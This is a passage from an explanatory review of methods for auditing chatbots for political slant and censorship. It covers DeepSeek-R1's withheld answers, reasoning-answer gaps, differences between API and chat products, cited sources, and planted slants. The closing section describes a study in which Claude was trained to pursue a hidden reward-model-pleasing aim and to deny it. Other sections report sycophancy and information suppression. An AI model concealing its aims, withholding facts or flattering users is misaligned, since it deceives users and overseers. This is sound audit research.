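For the same reason, the table doesn't rank the services by how much they censor. If a model has learned to leave out sensitive facts, an output filter has nothing to remove. Doubao's low numbers could mean that it is relatively open, or that its model already leaves out much of what the filter would otherwise block.

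Researchers asked Qwen five times in simplified Chinese why Qin Gang, a former foreign minister, had been dismissed. Once, it replied that he had not been dismissed and that his departure was a normal rotation of officials. The other four times, it cited reports of an extramarital affair. The false answer clearly wasn't due to a lack of information, but an auditor who had seen only that answer couldn't have known this.

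### DeepSeek without its filters

Lin noted that some of DeepSeek-R1's censorship remains when someone runs the published weights without the company's filters. *R1dacted* (Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) examined how much.

Naseh and colleagues first had to separate political censorship from ordinary safety refusals. An existing collection of 1,156 prompts about sensitive Chinese topics was unsuitable because many of them asked for something harmful, so OpenAI's o3-mini-high also declined about 83% of them. An auditor who tested only a Chinese model on this collection would have badly overestimated its political censorship. The researchers therefore gathered new prompts from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o, and removed any that one of three American models flagged as unsafe. They then kept the prompts that R1 wouldn't properly answer, about 10,030 of them.

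R1 openly refused only 2.7% of these questions. For the other 97.3%, it gave a stock reply with a favourable view of China, which a count of refusals would have missed. For example, when asked about the historical background of Taiwan's independence movement, it recited the official position that Taiwan has always belonged to China. The stock replies came without the written reasoning that R1 normally produces before an answer.

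The collection can't show how often R1 withholds answers, because Naseh and colleagues selected every prompt for that behaviour. They also wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive topics, and R1 withheld more than 90% of its answers on 86 of the topics. The lowest rate, for the Great Leap Forward, was 67%. These results are much better evidence that the model itself is strongly restricted, though only on topics that are sensitive in China.

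When the selected prompts were translated, the model withheld answers 99.6% of the time in Chinese, 81% in Korean and 61% in Farsi. The English rate is 100% because of how the prompts were selected, so it can't be compared with the others. But the same weights behave differently in different languages, even without a filter on the company's servers.

Naseh and colleagues then gave the 10,030 prompts to DeepSeek-V3, the company's general-purpose model, which withheld only about 13% of its answers. Using prompts on which R1 had failed exaggerates the contrast between the models, but R1's high rates of withheld answers on the fresh questions suggest that much of it is real. Since V3 contributed to R1's training, later training is a more likely cause of the difference than the original pretraining data.

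Six smaller models that DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 withheld at most 0.3% of their answers to the same prompts. A finding about R1 therefore doesn't necessarily apply to every model with R1 in its name.

A model can learn to withhold answers from very little data. Naseh and colleagues added 30 of R1's censored replies about Taiwan to a set of 1,000 training examples and trained a small Qwen model on them. The model then withheld answers to 191 of 200 new questions about Taiwan, while its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed. It also withheld answers on other sensitive topics about China that weren't in the added examples. An auditor who finds withheld answers on several topics therefore can't conclude that the developer targeted each one.

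### When the reasoning mentions more than the answer

R1 normally displays its reasoning, so an auditor can compare the reasoning with the final answer. Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) did this in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*. They used DeepSeek's own API to ask R1, in Chinese, to comment on 646 topics from China Digital Times, a news organisation that archives articles deleted from the Chinese internet.

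Only 12 topics (1.9%) produced an error message or a blank reply. For another 72, the reasoning contained at least one word from the topic, but the final answer contained none. This happened most often with topics about the legal system, politics and history.

These rates are far lower than those in *R1dacted*, partly because the two studies count different things. A stock reply that asserts China's claim to Taiwan contains the word "Taiwan", so Qiu and colleagues would count it as relevant, while Naseh and colleagues would count it as censored. Smaller imitations of R1 hardly ever withheld anything, so Qiu and colleagues can't be right that the rates differ because the earlier study tested such models with stricter moderation. It is harder to explain why the censored replies in *R1dacted* came without reasoning, when R1 produced reasoning for every topic in the API study apart from the 12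 that failed. The API may have used a different set-up, or a request for comment may affect the model differently from a direct question.

The same network can write both the reasoning and the answer, and training can teach it to consider a subject and then avoid it, so the reasoning isn't necessarily the model's uncensored view. The reasoning makes ignorance a less likely explanation for what the answer leaves out, but it doesn't show whether a filter changed the answer. An auditor could test for a filter by running the published weights on the same prompts and checking whether the reasoning and the answer still differ.

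The comparison group was also small. None of the 20 topics unrelated to China had this kind of gap, but if their true rate were also 11%, there would be about a 9% chance of finding none. Chance is a less convincing explanation, though, because a finer measure, the share of topic words in the reasoning that also appeared in the answer, was higher for the unrelated topics.

Qiu and colleagues tried to reconstruct the missing content by giving R1's reasoning to DeepSeek-V3 and treating V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. Words such as "transparency" and "fact" often appeared in V3's reply but not in R1's. This is weak evidence of suppression, because V3 was responding to a long piece of reasoning instead of a user's question and would probably have chosen different words anyway. V3 also withholds some political information.

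### Comparing languages and versions

An auditor can't run GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 without OpenAI's cooperation, because the company hasn't published their weights. Walker and Timoneda used outputs alone to try to separate the effect of training data from the effect of later filtering. They count reinforcement learning as filtering, though it changes the model itself.

They had both models complete the sentence "A woman who has an abortion is" 500 times in each of three languages. Almost all Polish text comes from Poland, where attitudes to abortion are relatively conservative, and almost all Swedish text comes from Sweden, where they are liberal. Walker and Timoneda reasoned that a difference between the languages within one model reflects the training data, and that a change between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 within one language reflects filtering. In symbols, this treats the slant in language $l$ and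 version $v$ as a sum,

$$\text{slant}_{l,v} = D_l + F_v,$$

where $D_l$ is the effect of the data in that language and $F_v$ is the effect of the filtering in that version.

If this were correct, the move to GPT-4 should have changed all the languages by about the same amount. Their coders' counts of liberal completions show otherwise:

| Language | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
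| Polish | 22% | 32% | +10 |
| Swedish | 29% | 43% | +13 |
| English | 26% | 90% | +64 |

Walker and Timoneda attribute the jump in English to OpenAI concentrating its efforts there. That is plausible, but it means that filtering affects the languages differently and could partly explain the gap between Swedish and Polish in GPT-4. The 8-point gap in GPT-3.5 is therefore the cleanest evidence about training data, though using it this way assumes that the Polish and Swedish sentences are equivalent. The Polish sentence describes an abortion in the past and the Swedish one uses the present tense, which could affect how a model continues them.

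Walker and Timoneda also write that the change between versions "can only be attributed to OpenAI's filtering methods". This is too strong, because GPT-4 is a larger model with newer training data, and either difference could have changed its completions. A better test would compare an open model's completions in several languages before and after post-training, so that the pretraining data stayed the same.

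Walker and Timoneda's second topic, Catalan independence, shows how easily withheld opinions can look like slant. The models completed "The independence of Catalonia will be" in Catalan and Spanish, and coders recorded whether each completion opposed independence. GPT-3.5 produced 64 opposing completions in Catalan and 169 in Spanish, while GPT-4 produced 14 and 84. Walker and Timoneda conclude that GPT-4 has a pro-independence bias. But their coding put neutral and favourable completions in the same category, so a model that stopped judging independence would get the same result as one that began to support it. They also report that GPT-4 made almost no judgments about whether independence would turn out well, and wrote mostly about who should decide.

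In a separate task, the models labelled 377 translated tweets by members of the US Congress as left-wing, right-wing or neither. Both models gave more left-wing labels in Swedish than in Polish, which Walker and Timoneda again attribute to Swedish society's politics. The direction of this result is hard to interpret, because a model that had absorbed conservative attitudes might label moderate tweets as left-wing, which would produce more left-wing labels in Polish.

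Models' answers don't always differ between languages in the way their training data would predict. For *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Ko, a Taiwanese legislator and computer scientist, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan. An answer passed if it acknowledged Taiwan's self-government and avoided Beijing's terms. Five of DeepSeek Chat's answers passed in traditional Chinese but only one in English, although Chinese text presumably contains more of Beijing's view. Ko suggests that the developer may have deliberately tuned the model to spread that view abroad.

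The evidence doesn't support such a specific conclusion. DeepSeek's result depends on four questions. Ko reports a p-value of 0.046, but an exact test, which suits such small numbers better, gives 0.125. Two other Chinese models differed by one question in the same direction, and a third by one in the opposite direction. The traditional characters used in Taiwan could also have led the model to assume the user was Taiwanese and adapt its answers. The study is still a useful warning that post-training, filters and sycophancy can all depend on language, so a difference between languages doesn't show that training data is the cause.

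### Refusals in a slant score

Refusals that fall mostly on one side leave a slant score uncertain, and they can also make a restricted model look more neutral than an unrestricted one.

Suppose an auditor asks 100 questions about a government with a poor record. She scores each answer −1 if critical, 0 if neutral and +1 if favourable. An unrestricted model gives 50 critical answers, 30 neutral ones and 20 favourable ones, so its average is −0.30. A second model would give the same answers, but it refuses 30 of the 50 questions that would have led to criticism. Its average is zero whether the auditor drops the refusals or counts them as neutral, because the remaining 20 critical answers and the 20 favourable ones cancel out.

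The second model appears perfectly balanced because it has withheld most of its criticism. The auditor would see from its 30% refusal rate that there was a problem, and she could investigate by asking the same questions about another government, much as Liu and colleagues changed the setting of their requests. If the model refused only two of those questions, she would have good evidence of unequal treatment, whatever the average score.

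A third model might answer all 100 questions but make those 30 answers neutral by leaving out the damaging facts. Its average would also be zero, and so would its refusal rate. To detect this, the auditor needs to decide in advance which facts a proper answer must contain. Pan and Xu did so for their accuracy test, in which a correct reply about Gao Yu had to say that she is a journalist and that the authorities had arrested her.

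## Chat products compared with developer access

The public talks to chatbots through an app or a website, but most auditors send their questions through the API, because a script can submit thousands of prompts overnight and save every answer. Testing the website is much slower. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) limited themselves to 150 queries every three hours in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, partly to avoid triggering the companies' bot defences. At that pace, collecting the 148,302 texts in the Swedish writing audit would have taken about four months.

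An API normally leaves out the chat product's hidden system prompt, its memory and sometimes its filters, and web search runs only if the developer turns it on. An API audit therefore applies to the product only if these differences have little effect on the results.

### The same questions by two routes

Wang and colleagues tested this in spring 2026 on seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. They sent identical prompts to each chat product and to the closest matching model in the API, within seconds of each other, so that an update was unlikely to come between them. They used new accounts, turned off memory and (where they could) web search, and sent each prompt five times. The prompts came from nine existing benchmarks. Six test knowledge and reasoning, and the other three cover social bias, factual reliability and sycophancy.

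All seven systems did better through the API than in the chat products, by 3.4 percentage points on average. They were also slightly more consistent through the API. Two attempts at the same question were both right or both wrong 96.9% of the time through the API and 94.8% of the time in the chat products.

BBQ, a social bias benchmark, describes a short scene and asks about the people in it. The model can name either of two people or groups, or answer that there is not enough information. A model that relies on stereotypes will sometimes name someone without good reason. On a sample of 200 questions, the models averaged 93.3% through the API and 91.1% in the products. Six of the seven did worse in the product. The exception was GPT-5.3 Instant, which scored 91.5% through the API and 93.9% in ChatGPT. GPT-5.4 Thinking fell from 92.8% to 90.8%, so it scored higher than GPT-5.3 Instant through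 the API but lower in ChatGPT.

That reversal may not be stable. When the researchers repeated the test from three ChatGPT accounts, GPT-5.3 scored 93.9%, 90.7% and 93.8%. The differences between accounts could be due to chance (p = 0.08), but an auditor using only the second account would have found that the two models scored about the same.

BBQ also provides little evidence about politics. Its questions concern stereotypes about race, sex, age and income, and a lower score indicates more mistakes but not which side they favour.

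The sycophancy results are probably more relevant to political audits. This test uses pairs of posts in which someone asks whether they behaved badly. The writer is in the right in the original post and in the wrong in the altered version, so a model that takes the writer's side both times counts as sycophantic. On average, the models did this for 21% of pairs through the API and 33% in the products. For Claude Haiku 4.5 the figures were 27% and 56%, but GPT-5.3 was slightly less sycophantic in ChatGPT than through the API. If products also defer more to users who state their politics, API experiments understate how far political answers move, but none of the nine benchmarks tests this.

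### Can the API imitate the product?

An auditor who could copy the chat product's settings into the API could have both speed and realism. Wang and colleagues tried this for five of the systems, using publicly available versions of the companies' system prompts. Across 45 combinations of system and benchmark, the average gap in accuracy between the product and the API was about as large with the prompts as without them.

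The prompts helped in some cases, although the average doesn't show it. On BBQ, they brought four of the five systems closer to their products and cut the typical gap from about 2.5 points to 1.4. On the sycophancy test, GPT-5.4 came within about 2 points of its product, while Claude Opus 4.6's gap grew from 11 points to 20. The prompts also made the API's answers less consistent, much like the products' answers. Hidden instructions clearly affect the answers, but an auditor can't assume that adding a copy of them will bring the API closer to the product. The copies may also have been incomplete or out of date, so the experiment doesn't show how well the real prompts would have worked.

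Changing the randomness of sampling or the amount of reasoning had no significant effect on BBQ scores in any of the four models tested.

A more basic problem is that nobody outside the companies knows exactly which model answers in the chat product. Wang and colleagues matched products to API models by name and documentation, but the same name can cover different versions of the weights, so part of the gap between API and product may come from the models themselves. Factors that outsiders can't see may have a large effect. In the check across accounts, Claude Sonnet scored about 84% on BBQ in the chat product, but it had scored 93% in the main experiment. The reason is unclear, and the difference is about twice the largest gap between API and product for any system on that benchmark.

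### Are the products more cautious?

A company might filter its public website more heavily than a service for developers, who can add their own safeguards. To test for this difference, Lipphardt, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Standards*, gave 100 sensitive prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 in October 2025, through both the website and the developer service. The prompts covered topics including religion, political ideology, hate speech, sexuality and crime, and ranged from "What happened in Tiananmen Square?" to expressions of hatred.

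Two of the researchers and two model judges then compared the answers in each pair and decided which was more "moderated", meaning more restricted, evasive or cautious. The table shows how many of the 100 pairs went each way:

| Evaluator | Gemini: web more moderated | Gemini: API more moderated | ChatGPT: web more moderated | ChatGPT: API more moderated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 6 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
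| GPT-4o | 18 | 9 | 18 | 13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42 | 6 | 78 | 5 |

GPT-4o's figures, 18% on the web against 9% and 13% through the API, are the shares of pairs in which one answer was more moderated than the other. The paper's abstract wrongly presents them as moderation rates. GPT-4o rated most of the pairs equally moderated.

Lipphardt and colleagues conclude that the websites are consistently more restrictive. Every row of the table supports this, but most of the evidence is weak. If the two routes were equally restrictive, a split at least as uneven as 18 to 13 would occur by chance almost half the time, and one at least as uneven as 18 to 9 about one time in eight. Claude's splits are far too uneven to be chance, but Claude judged the ChatGPT website more restrictive in 78 pairs, while the human annotators did so in only 3. Agreement between humans and model judges, measured by Cohen's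 kappa, ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 on moderation and never exceeded 0.30 even on the simpler question of whether two answers were similar.

The instructions to the judges may explain some of this. Under them, extra warnings and missing detail counted as moderation, and each answer was labelled, apparently as web or API, so the judges may have known what to expect. A separate classifier, which rated answers one at a time, gave mixed results. It labelled 86% of ChatGPT's web answers and 26% of its API answers as moderated, but for Gemini the rate was higher through the API (89%) than on the web (78%).

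The researchers also placed their instruction differently on the two routes. In the API, they used "You are an expert at responding to statements" as the system prompt. On the website, they had to type it into the user's message, underneath whatever system prompt the company had supplied. Models often give a system prompt more weight than a user's message, so some of the difference could come from the placement. Typing the instruction into the user's message on both routes would have removed this problem. Asking each question several times would have shown how often two answers from the same route differ in caution, but the researchers collected only one answer per route.

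Chat products can have obvious restrictions. *DSA, AIA, and LLMs* (2025), an audit of how chatbots handle elections, found that Gemini answered only 2% of the audit's election prompts, while ChatGPT answered most of them. Someone who tests only the API can't tell whether the product has a block like Gemini's, particularly if a filter outside the model does the blocking, as in several Chinese services.

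A chat product can be more or less careful than the API version of the same model. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) had a simulated user hold 20-turn conversations with ChatGPT about subjects such as vaccine conspiracies and delusions of grandeur. GPT-4o flattered the user, reinforced delusions and escalated the conversation nearly twice as much through the API as in the chat product. With GPT-5, the product behaved somewhat worse than the API. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression?* (2026) gave psychological questionnaires to seven models by both routes and found the API versions less hostile. Because the direction of the gap varies between models, an auditor can't estimate a product's score by adding a fixed amount to the API score.

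### Which news outlets a chatbot cites

A chat product with web search can also slant an answer through the articles it picks, even if it summarises each one fairly.

A German study, *ChatGPT as a news recommender system*, compared the sources that ChatGPT cited on its website and through the API. According to The Decoder, the researchers collected more than 24,000 answers to news questions over five weeks. Welt.de and Bild.de, two conservative titles owned by Axel Springer, a publisher that licenses its content to OpenAI, made up about 13% of the references on the website and 2% through the API. Welt.de ranked first on the website and 61st in the API, while Bild.de ranked 5th and 158th. The API relied more on encyclopedias and little-known sites.

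The licence may explain Springer's prominence on the website, but a general preference for well-known outlets could account for part of it. The website also cited public broadcasters almost three times as often as the API did (34.6% of sources against 12.2%), and its sources overlapped more with Germany's most popular news brands. Comparing licensed and unlicensed outlets with similar audiences would help to separate the two explanations.

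Despite the Springer titles, the average political leaning of the cited outlets stayed close to that of the German population. Even if these titles were a full point further right on the seven-point scale than the outlets they replaced, 11 extra percentage points of citations would move the average by only 0.11.

In *Auditing LLM Editorial Bias in News Media Exposure*, Minici, Consonni and colleagues (2025) compared three models with Google News. Every evening for a week in May 2025, they used APIs with web search to ask GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash for the ten latest articles on each of 24 topics, and collected Google News results for the same topics. Over the week, Google News returned articles from about 20 different outlets per topic, compared with 15 for Gemini, 13 for Claude and 11 for GPT, though the difference between Gemini and Google News could have been due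 to chance.

GPT and Claude chose outlets further to the right than Google News did, and Gemini chose outlets slightly further to the left. Minici and colleagues cite an earlier audit which found that Google's own news selection leans left, so a selection to the right of it is not necessarily right-wing and could be closer to the centre. OpenAI's models usually score left of centre on questionnaires, and an auditor could not have predicted from those scores that GPT would choose outlets further to the right than Google's. Auditors therefore have to measure the slant of a model's sources separately from the slant of its writing.

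The models' choice of outlets also varied less with the user than models' opinions do. Minici and colleagues told the models that the reader was left-wing or right-wing, rich or poor, young or old, or male or female, and found no significant change in the results.

They also checked 68 outlets that have partnerships with OpenAI. GPT-4o mini ranked these outlets higher than the other systems did and gave them more of the available places. Popularity is unlikely to fully explain this, since all the systems handled the same topics. This result came through the API, where the German study found very little of Springer. Partners' visibility may therefore depend on the language, the country or the model, as well as on whether people use the API or the chat product.

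In Britain, by contrast, the favoured outlet was left-leaning. *Revealed*, an analysis by the think tank Institute for Public Policy Research (IPPR), found the Guardian in 58% of ChatGPT's answers to news questions, the Telegraph in 4% and GB News in 3%. The BBC didn't appear in any answers from ChatGPT or Gemini, which IPPR blames partly on unclear rules between AI companies and publishers. The sample was small, consisting of 100 hypothetical queries put to four tools (Nielsen, 2026, *Generative AI news discovery looks much more concentrated*).

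The Guardian's owner also has a partnership with OpenAI. If such deals caused these patterns, the same business practice helps a conservative publisher in Germany and a centre-left one in Britain, and neither pattern is evidence of the model's own politics.

A chat product and the API can give the same answer but cite different sources, a difference that comparing answers alone would miss. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) ran BBQ with search turned on and found that the two often chose the same option but cited different pages to support it. It counted 356 distinct sources in the chat product and 179 through the API.

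### What to record and what to vary

Before blaming a difference on the route, an auditor needs to know how much the answers vary within one route. Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges of Auditing*, show how to find out. They put 50 health questions to ChatGPT and to OpenAI's API, three times each, and compared the websites that GPT-5.4 cited. If $A$ and $B$ are the sets of sites cited in two answers, their overlap is

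$$J(A,B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

the number of sites in both answers divided by the number in either. Two answers that cite four sites each and share two have an overlap of 2/6, or 33%.

Answers from different routes overlapped by 29.8% on average, but two answers to the same question from the same route overlapped by only 39%. The route accounts for the difference of about 9 points, and most of the disagreement would have occurred even within a single route. Answers to other kinds of request can vary much less. When Minici and colleagues repeatedly asked GPT-4o mini for news, the median overlap between the lists of articles was 80%.

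The date of a test matters because companies change models without renaming them. In August 2025, the API version of GPT-5 that OpenAI provides for developers who want ChatGPT's behaviour showed about ten times as much harmful as helpful behaviour in the conversations about delusions. When Kirgis and colleagues tested it under the same name in October, helpful behaviour was far more common. The results for GPT-4o hardly changed between the two tests, so a difference in procedure probably doesn't explain the change in GPT-5.

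The account matters mainly because memory and custom instructions can shift ChatGPT's answers towards the user's apparent politics, as *Prioritize Economy or Climate Action?* (2025) also found. The subscription plan may also determine which model answers. Location is likely to matter most when search is on, since the same question can return different news outlets in Munich and Manchester.

An audit that others can interpret and repeat would cover at least the following:

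| | Record | Vary |
|---|---|---|
| Route | App, website or API; model name; system prompt and settings | Send a sample of the prompts by both routes |
| Date | Day and time of every prompt; announced updates | Repeat a fixed set of prompts every few weeks |
| Account | Free or paid plan; memory; custom instructions | Use several identical accounts, then accounts with a history |
| Location | Country and language settings | Send the same prompts from more than one place |
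| Search | Whether the system searched; every source it cited | Compare answers with search on and off |
| Repeated runs | Every answer, including refusals and errors | Ask each question several times on each route |

Trying every combination through a website would take far too long, but an auditor can use a small product test to correct a large API test. She sends all her prompts through the API and a random sample of them through the product as well, then calculates

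$$\text{product slant} \approx \text{API slant, all prompts} + (\text{product slant} - \text{API slant, sample only}).$$

Suppose 5,000 prompts give an average slant of −0.30 through the API. On a sample of 200 of those prompts, the API averages −0.28 and the chat product averages −0.20, which is 0.08 further right. Adding that difference to the API's full average gives an estimate of −0.22 for the product on all 5,000 prompts.

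The sample has to be large enough to measure the gap. If the difference between routes has a standard deviation of 0.5 from prompt to prompt, 200 prompts measure the average gap to within about 0.07, barely enough to detect a gap of 0.08. She would also have to repeat the sample after every update, because the correction for one version of a model may have the wrong sign for the next.

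## Tests on models with a deliberately planted slant

If a questionnaire places a model left of centre and an essay test places it in the middle, an auditor has no known answer to check them against. Researchers can create one by planting a slant in a model and testing whether an audit method finds it. They have planted slants using biased instructions, fine-tuning (further training on a fairly small set of examples) and state-scripted news in the training data, and have also given a model an aim that it learned to conceal.

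### Biased instructions

The quickest way to plant a slant is to add a sentence to the system prompt. Kröger and Barkett (2025) did this in *Don't Change My View* to test a method for monitoring a chatbot over time. The auditor asks the same questions before and after a suspected change, then compares the two sets of answers with a permutation test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed.

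Suppose she scores answers from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative). Four answers from before the change score 1, 2, 2 and 3, and four from after it score 5, 6, 6 and 7. The averages are 2 and 6, a gap of 4 points. If nothing had changed, every way of splitting the eight answers into a "before" group of four and an "after" group of four would be equally likely. There are 70 such splits, and only two of them give a gap of 4 points, the real one and the same split with the labels swapped. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.03, which is below the usual threshold of 0.05.

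Kröger and Barkett don't score the answers for politics. They use an embedding model, which converts each text into a long list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They average the lists in each set and measure how closely the two averages, $\mu_1$ and $\mu_2$, point in the same direction:

$$s = \frac{\mu_1 \cdot \mu_2}{\lVert\mu_1\rVert\,\lVert\mu_2\rVert}.$$

They then shuffle the answers to each question between the two sets many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which $s$ is no higher than in the real data.

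Some of the biased prompts gave the model one of 20 religious outlooks. Others gave it sympathy for one of 20 political controversies, mostly conspiracy theories, and told it not to state that sympathy openly. The political test used general questions about subjects such as inequality and schools.

| Planted slant | Changed prompts detected | False alarms on unchanged prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Religious outlook (three models) | 222 of 231 | 3 of 69 |
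| Political controversy (three models) | 185 of 186 | 2 of 114 |
| Conservative Christian version of Grok 4's prompt | 37 of 37 | 0 of 13 |

Nine of the ten misses involved religion. Some of those outlooks, such as the belief that all religions contain some truth, may hardly change what a chatbot writes. The Grok result is limited evidence because Kröger and Barkett wrote only one biased version of that prompt, so they caught the same slant 37 times.

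The test is sensitive, but it responds to any change in the text. In the control pairs the two prompts were identical, so the experiment doesn't show what would happen if a company added a politically neutral sentence. Levin and colleagues, who designed the original test to check whether someone had copied a system prompt, found that even typing errors in a prompt could trigger it. Kröger and Barkett acknowledge this limitation and suggest following a positive result with a method that measures political position.

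A low p-value doesn't show which way the answers moved, either. The test also can't find a slant that was there from the start, because the auditor's first batch of answers becomes the standard for later ones. In one of Kröger and Barkett's examples, a model given the plain prompt "You are a helpful assistant" replied that most people agree abortion should be "safe, legal, and rare", a phrase Bill Clinton made famous. Many opponents of abortion would call that answer slanted, but the test would treat it as the neutral baseline.

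Repeated monitoring also produces false alarms. If a product hasn't changed, an auditor who checks ten topics every week at a significance threshold of 0.05 should expect about one false alarm every two weeks. A stricter threshold would make them less frequent.

### Liberal and conservative versions of one model

In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) used fine-tuning, which puts the slant into the weights, to make a liberal and a conservative version of both GPT-3.5 and a very small Llama model. They gave these four versions and the two originals 105 statements about American economic and social policy, 105 times each. The models answered in their own words, and another model sorted each answer into one of four levels of agreement or a fifth category, "prefer not to answer".

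Wachter and colleagues analysed the results with item response theory, which exam designers use because some questions are harder than others and some separate strong students from weak ones better. They first modelled whether a model answers at all. In the standard form of their equation,

$$P(\text{non-answer}) = \frac{e^{\alpha(\theta-\beta)}}{1+e^{\alpha(\theta-\beta)}},$$

where $\theta$ is the model's general tendency to avoid taking a side, $\beta$ is the level of that tendency at which a model avoids this particular statement half the time, and $\alpha$ is how sharply the statement separates cautious models from outspoken ones. If $\theta$ is 2 points above $\beta$, the chance of a non-answer is 88% when $\alpha$ is 1 and 73% when $\alpha$ is 0.5. They then fitted a separate model of left-right lean to the remaining answers.

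| | Original | Liberal version | Conservative version |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5: non-answers | 92.6% | 0.4% | 1.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B: non-answers | 55.0% | 3.5% | 12.6% |

Measuring non-answers separately from lean improves on methods that drop refusals or count them as neutral. Wachter and colleagues also conclude that off-the-shelf models are much less biased than earlier studies suggested, but their evidence for that is weaker. GPT-3.5 took a side on only about 8 of the 105 statements in a typical run, so its lean score is based on very few answers. The sorting scheme also had no category for answers that argue both sides, so these were probably counted as non-answers.

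The original models' lean scores fell between those of the liberal and conservative versions, which Wachter and colleagues take as a sign of balance. This test is easy to pass, because if the liberal version scores −3 and the conservative one +3, a model scoring −1.5 passes even though it is halfway from zero to the liberal version.

Reference models are more useful for checking the audit method itself. A method is useless if it can't tell the liberal version from the conservative one, and its neutral point is wrong if it places the conservative version in the centre. Rozado's word lists had something like the second problem when a model trained to lean right used Republican terms only slightly more often than Democratic ones.

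The table also shows that a planted slant can be unnatural. Fine-tuning changed the models' politics and also made them take sides far more often. An auditor could have identified all four altered models from the drop in non-answers alone.

### State-scripted news

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, planted a slant using the kind of text that might appear in a model's pretraining data. They trained copies of Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model whose original training included very little Chinese, on up to 64,000 Chinese documents. One copy was trained on news articles that the government had scripted for newspapers to print. Another was trained on unscripted articles from state-controlled media, matched to the scripted ones by topic, year and length, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave all the copies the same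 English training in how to answer questions.

GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics, asked in Chinese, with those of a Llama 2 that hadn't been trained on the Chinese documents. It picked the answer more favourable to the Chinese government, so it would pick an unchanged copy's answer about 50% of the time. For a copy trained on only 6,400 scripted articles, it did so almost 80% of the time, with a margin of error of about 7 points.

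The copies trained on web pages and unscripted news also became more favourable to the government, but less so than the one trained on scripted news. Comparing the copies helps check whether any Chinese text, or any news about these events, would have had the same effect. The original model and the one trained on web pages answered yes when asked whether China is an autocracy. The one trained on unscripted news answered no and described the system as a hybrid, while the one trained on scripted news answered that China is a democracy.

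A win rate measures how often an answer is more favourable, not by how much. A copy that was very slightly more favourable in every answer would win 100% of the comparisons. The autocracy answers suggest that some of the changes were large, but they are only one example.

The experiment also used scripted text much more heavily than commercial training is likely to. In this phase, the first copy was trained only on scripted documents, and the phase came late in training, when examples tend to have more influence. By comparison, Waight and colleagues traced 1.64% of the documents in a large public collection of Chinese web text to state-scripted or state-curated news, and between 3% and 24% of those that mentioned political leaders and institutions. The experiment shows that data alone can produce this slant, without a biased rater or hidden instruction. As Waight and colleagues acknowledge,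 it doesn't show how much of a commercial model's slant comes from such data.

The planted slant was strongest in Chinese and spread most to languages with similar writing, such as Japanese. If a commercial model has learned from the same kind of news, its answers in Chinese should also be more favourable to the government than its answers in English. Waight and colleagues had begun to test this on GPT-3.5 before they ran the training experiment. Nine people compared pairs of its answers, translated to hide the original language. They judged the answer to the Chinese prompt more favourable 75.3% of the time for questions about China, and 52.8% of the time for other questions.

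GPT-3.5 favours the government more in Chinese, which is consistent with the training experiment's finding that scripted news can produce a slant that is strongest in Chinese. This doesn't prove that such news caused the difference in GPT-3.5. Differences in post-training between languages could also have caused it, and an auditor outside OpenAI can't retrain GPT-3.5 without the Chinese news to check.

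### A concealed aim

The most elaborate planted flaw is not political, but it led to a rare direct comparison of auditors with different levels of access to the model. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues planted the flaw in a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. During reinforcement learning from human feedback, a second network, called a reward model, scores answers by predicting how human raters would judge them. The researchers wrote fake documents that described 52 odd biases in reward models, such as scoring any recipe higher if it includes chocolate. They trained Claude on these documents, then rewarded it for catering to 47 of the biases.

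Claude began to cater to the other five as well, which suggests it had learned a general aim of pleasing reward models rather than just 47 separate habits. Marks and colleagues also trained it not to admit this aim, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong.

| Team | Access | Found the aim? | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights and training data | Yes | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights and training data | Yes | 31 |
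| 3 | Weights and training data, but only queried the model | Yes | 10 |
| 4 | API only | No | Over 70 |

Team 4 noticed plenty of strange behaviour but identified less than 15% of the related habits and never found their common cause. It couldn't rule out that somebody had trained each habit directly. Similarly, an auditor who finds that a chatbot leans left on ten topics can't tell from that alone whether each leaning was trained separately or all ten came from one preference among the raters.

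The other teams got their answer from the training data, but that data was unusually helpful. About 450 of the 4.5 million text samples they received were the fake documents, which explicitly describe the reward models' supposed preferences. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) calls data access crucial in the exercise, but warns that real training data may contain no small subset that fully explains a model's behavior. If a model picked up a political lean from millions of ordinary web pages, auditors would find no such documents.

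Querying the model also revealed more than the table suggests. Team 3 started Claude's reply for it with a private note about what it should remember not to mention. Claude sometimes continued the note with references to reward models, which gave the team words to search for in the data. Marks and colleagues believe that a team with no data could have solved the puzzle by asking Claude about those references. One team's failure in a contest between four teams of different sizes is weak evidence that outputs were insufficient, though it is better evidence that working from them was slow.

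Teams 1 and 2 used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into "features" that often correspond to recognisable concepts. Team 1 found the fake documents in 90 minutes by checking which features were active when Claude read a sentence about an AI with worrying behaviour. Anthropic later found that a simple search of the training data for texts similar to that sentence worked just as well. The autoencoders did better when the search started from a recipe with unwanted chocolate. Searching for similar texts turned up only more recipes, while some of the active features led to the documents about reward models. By switching these features on and off, the researchers could also show that the features caused the chocolate to appear.

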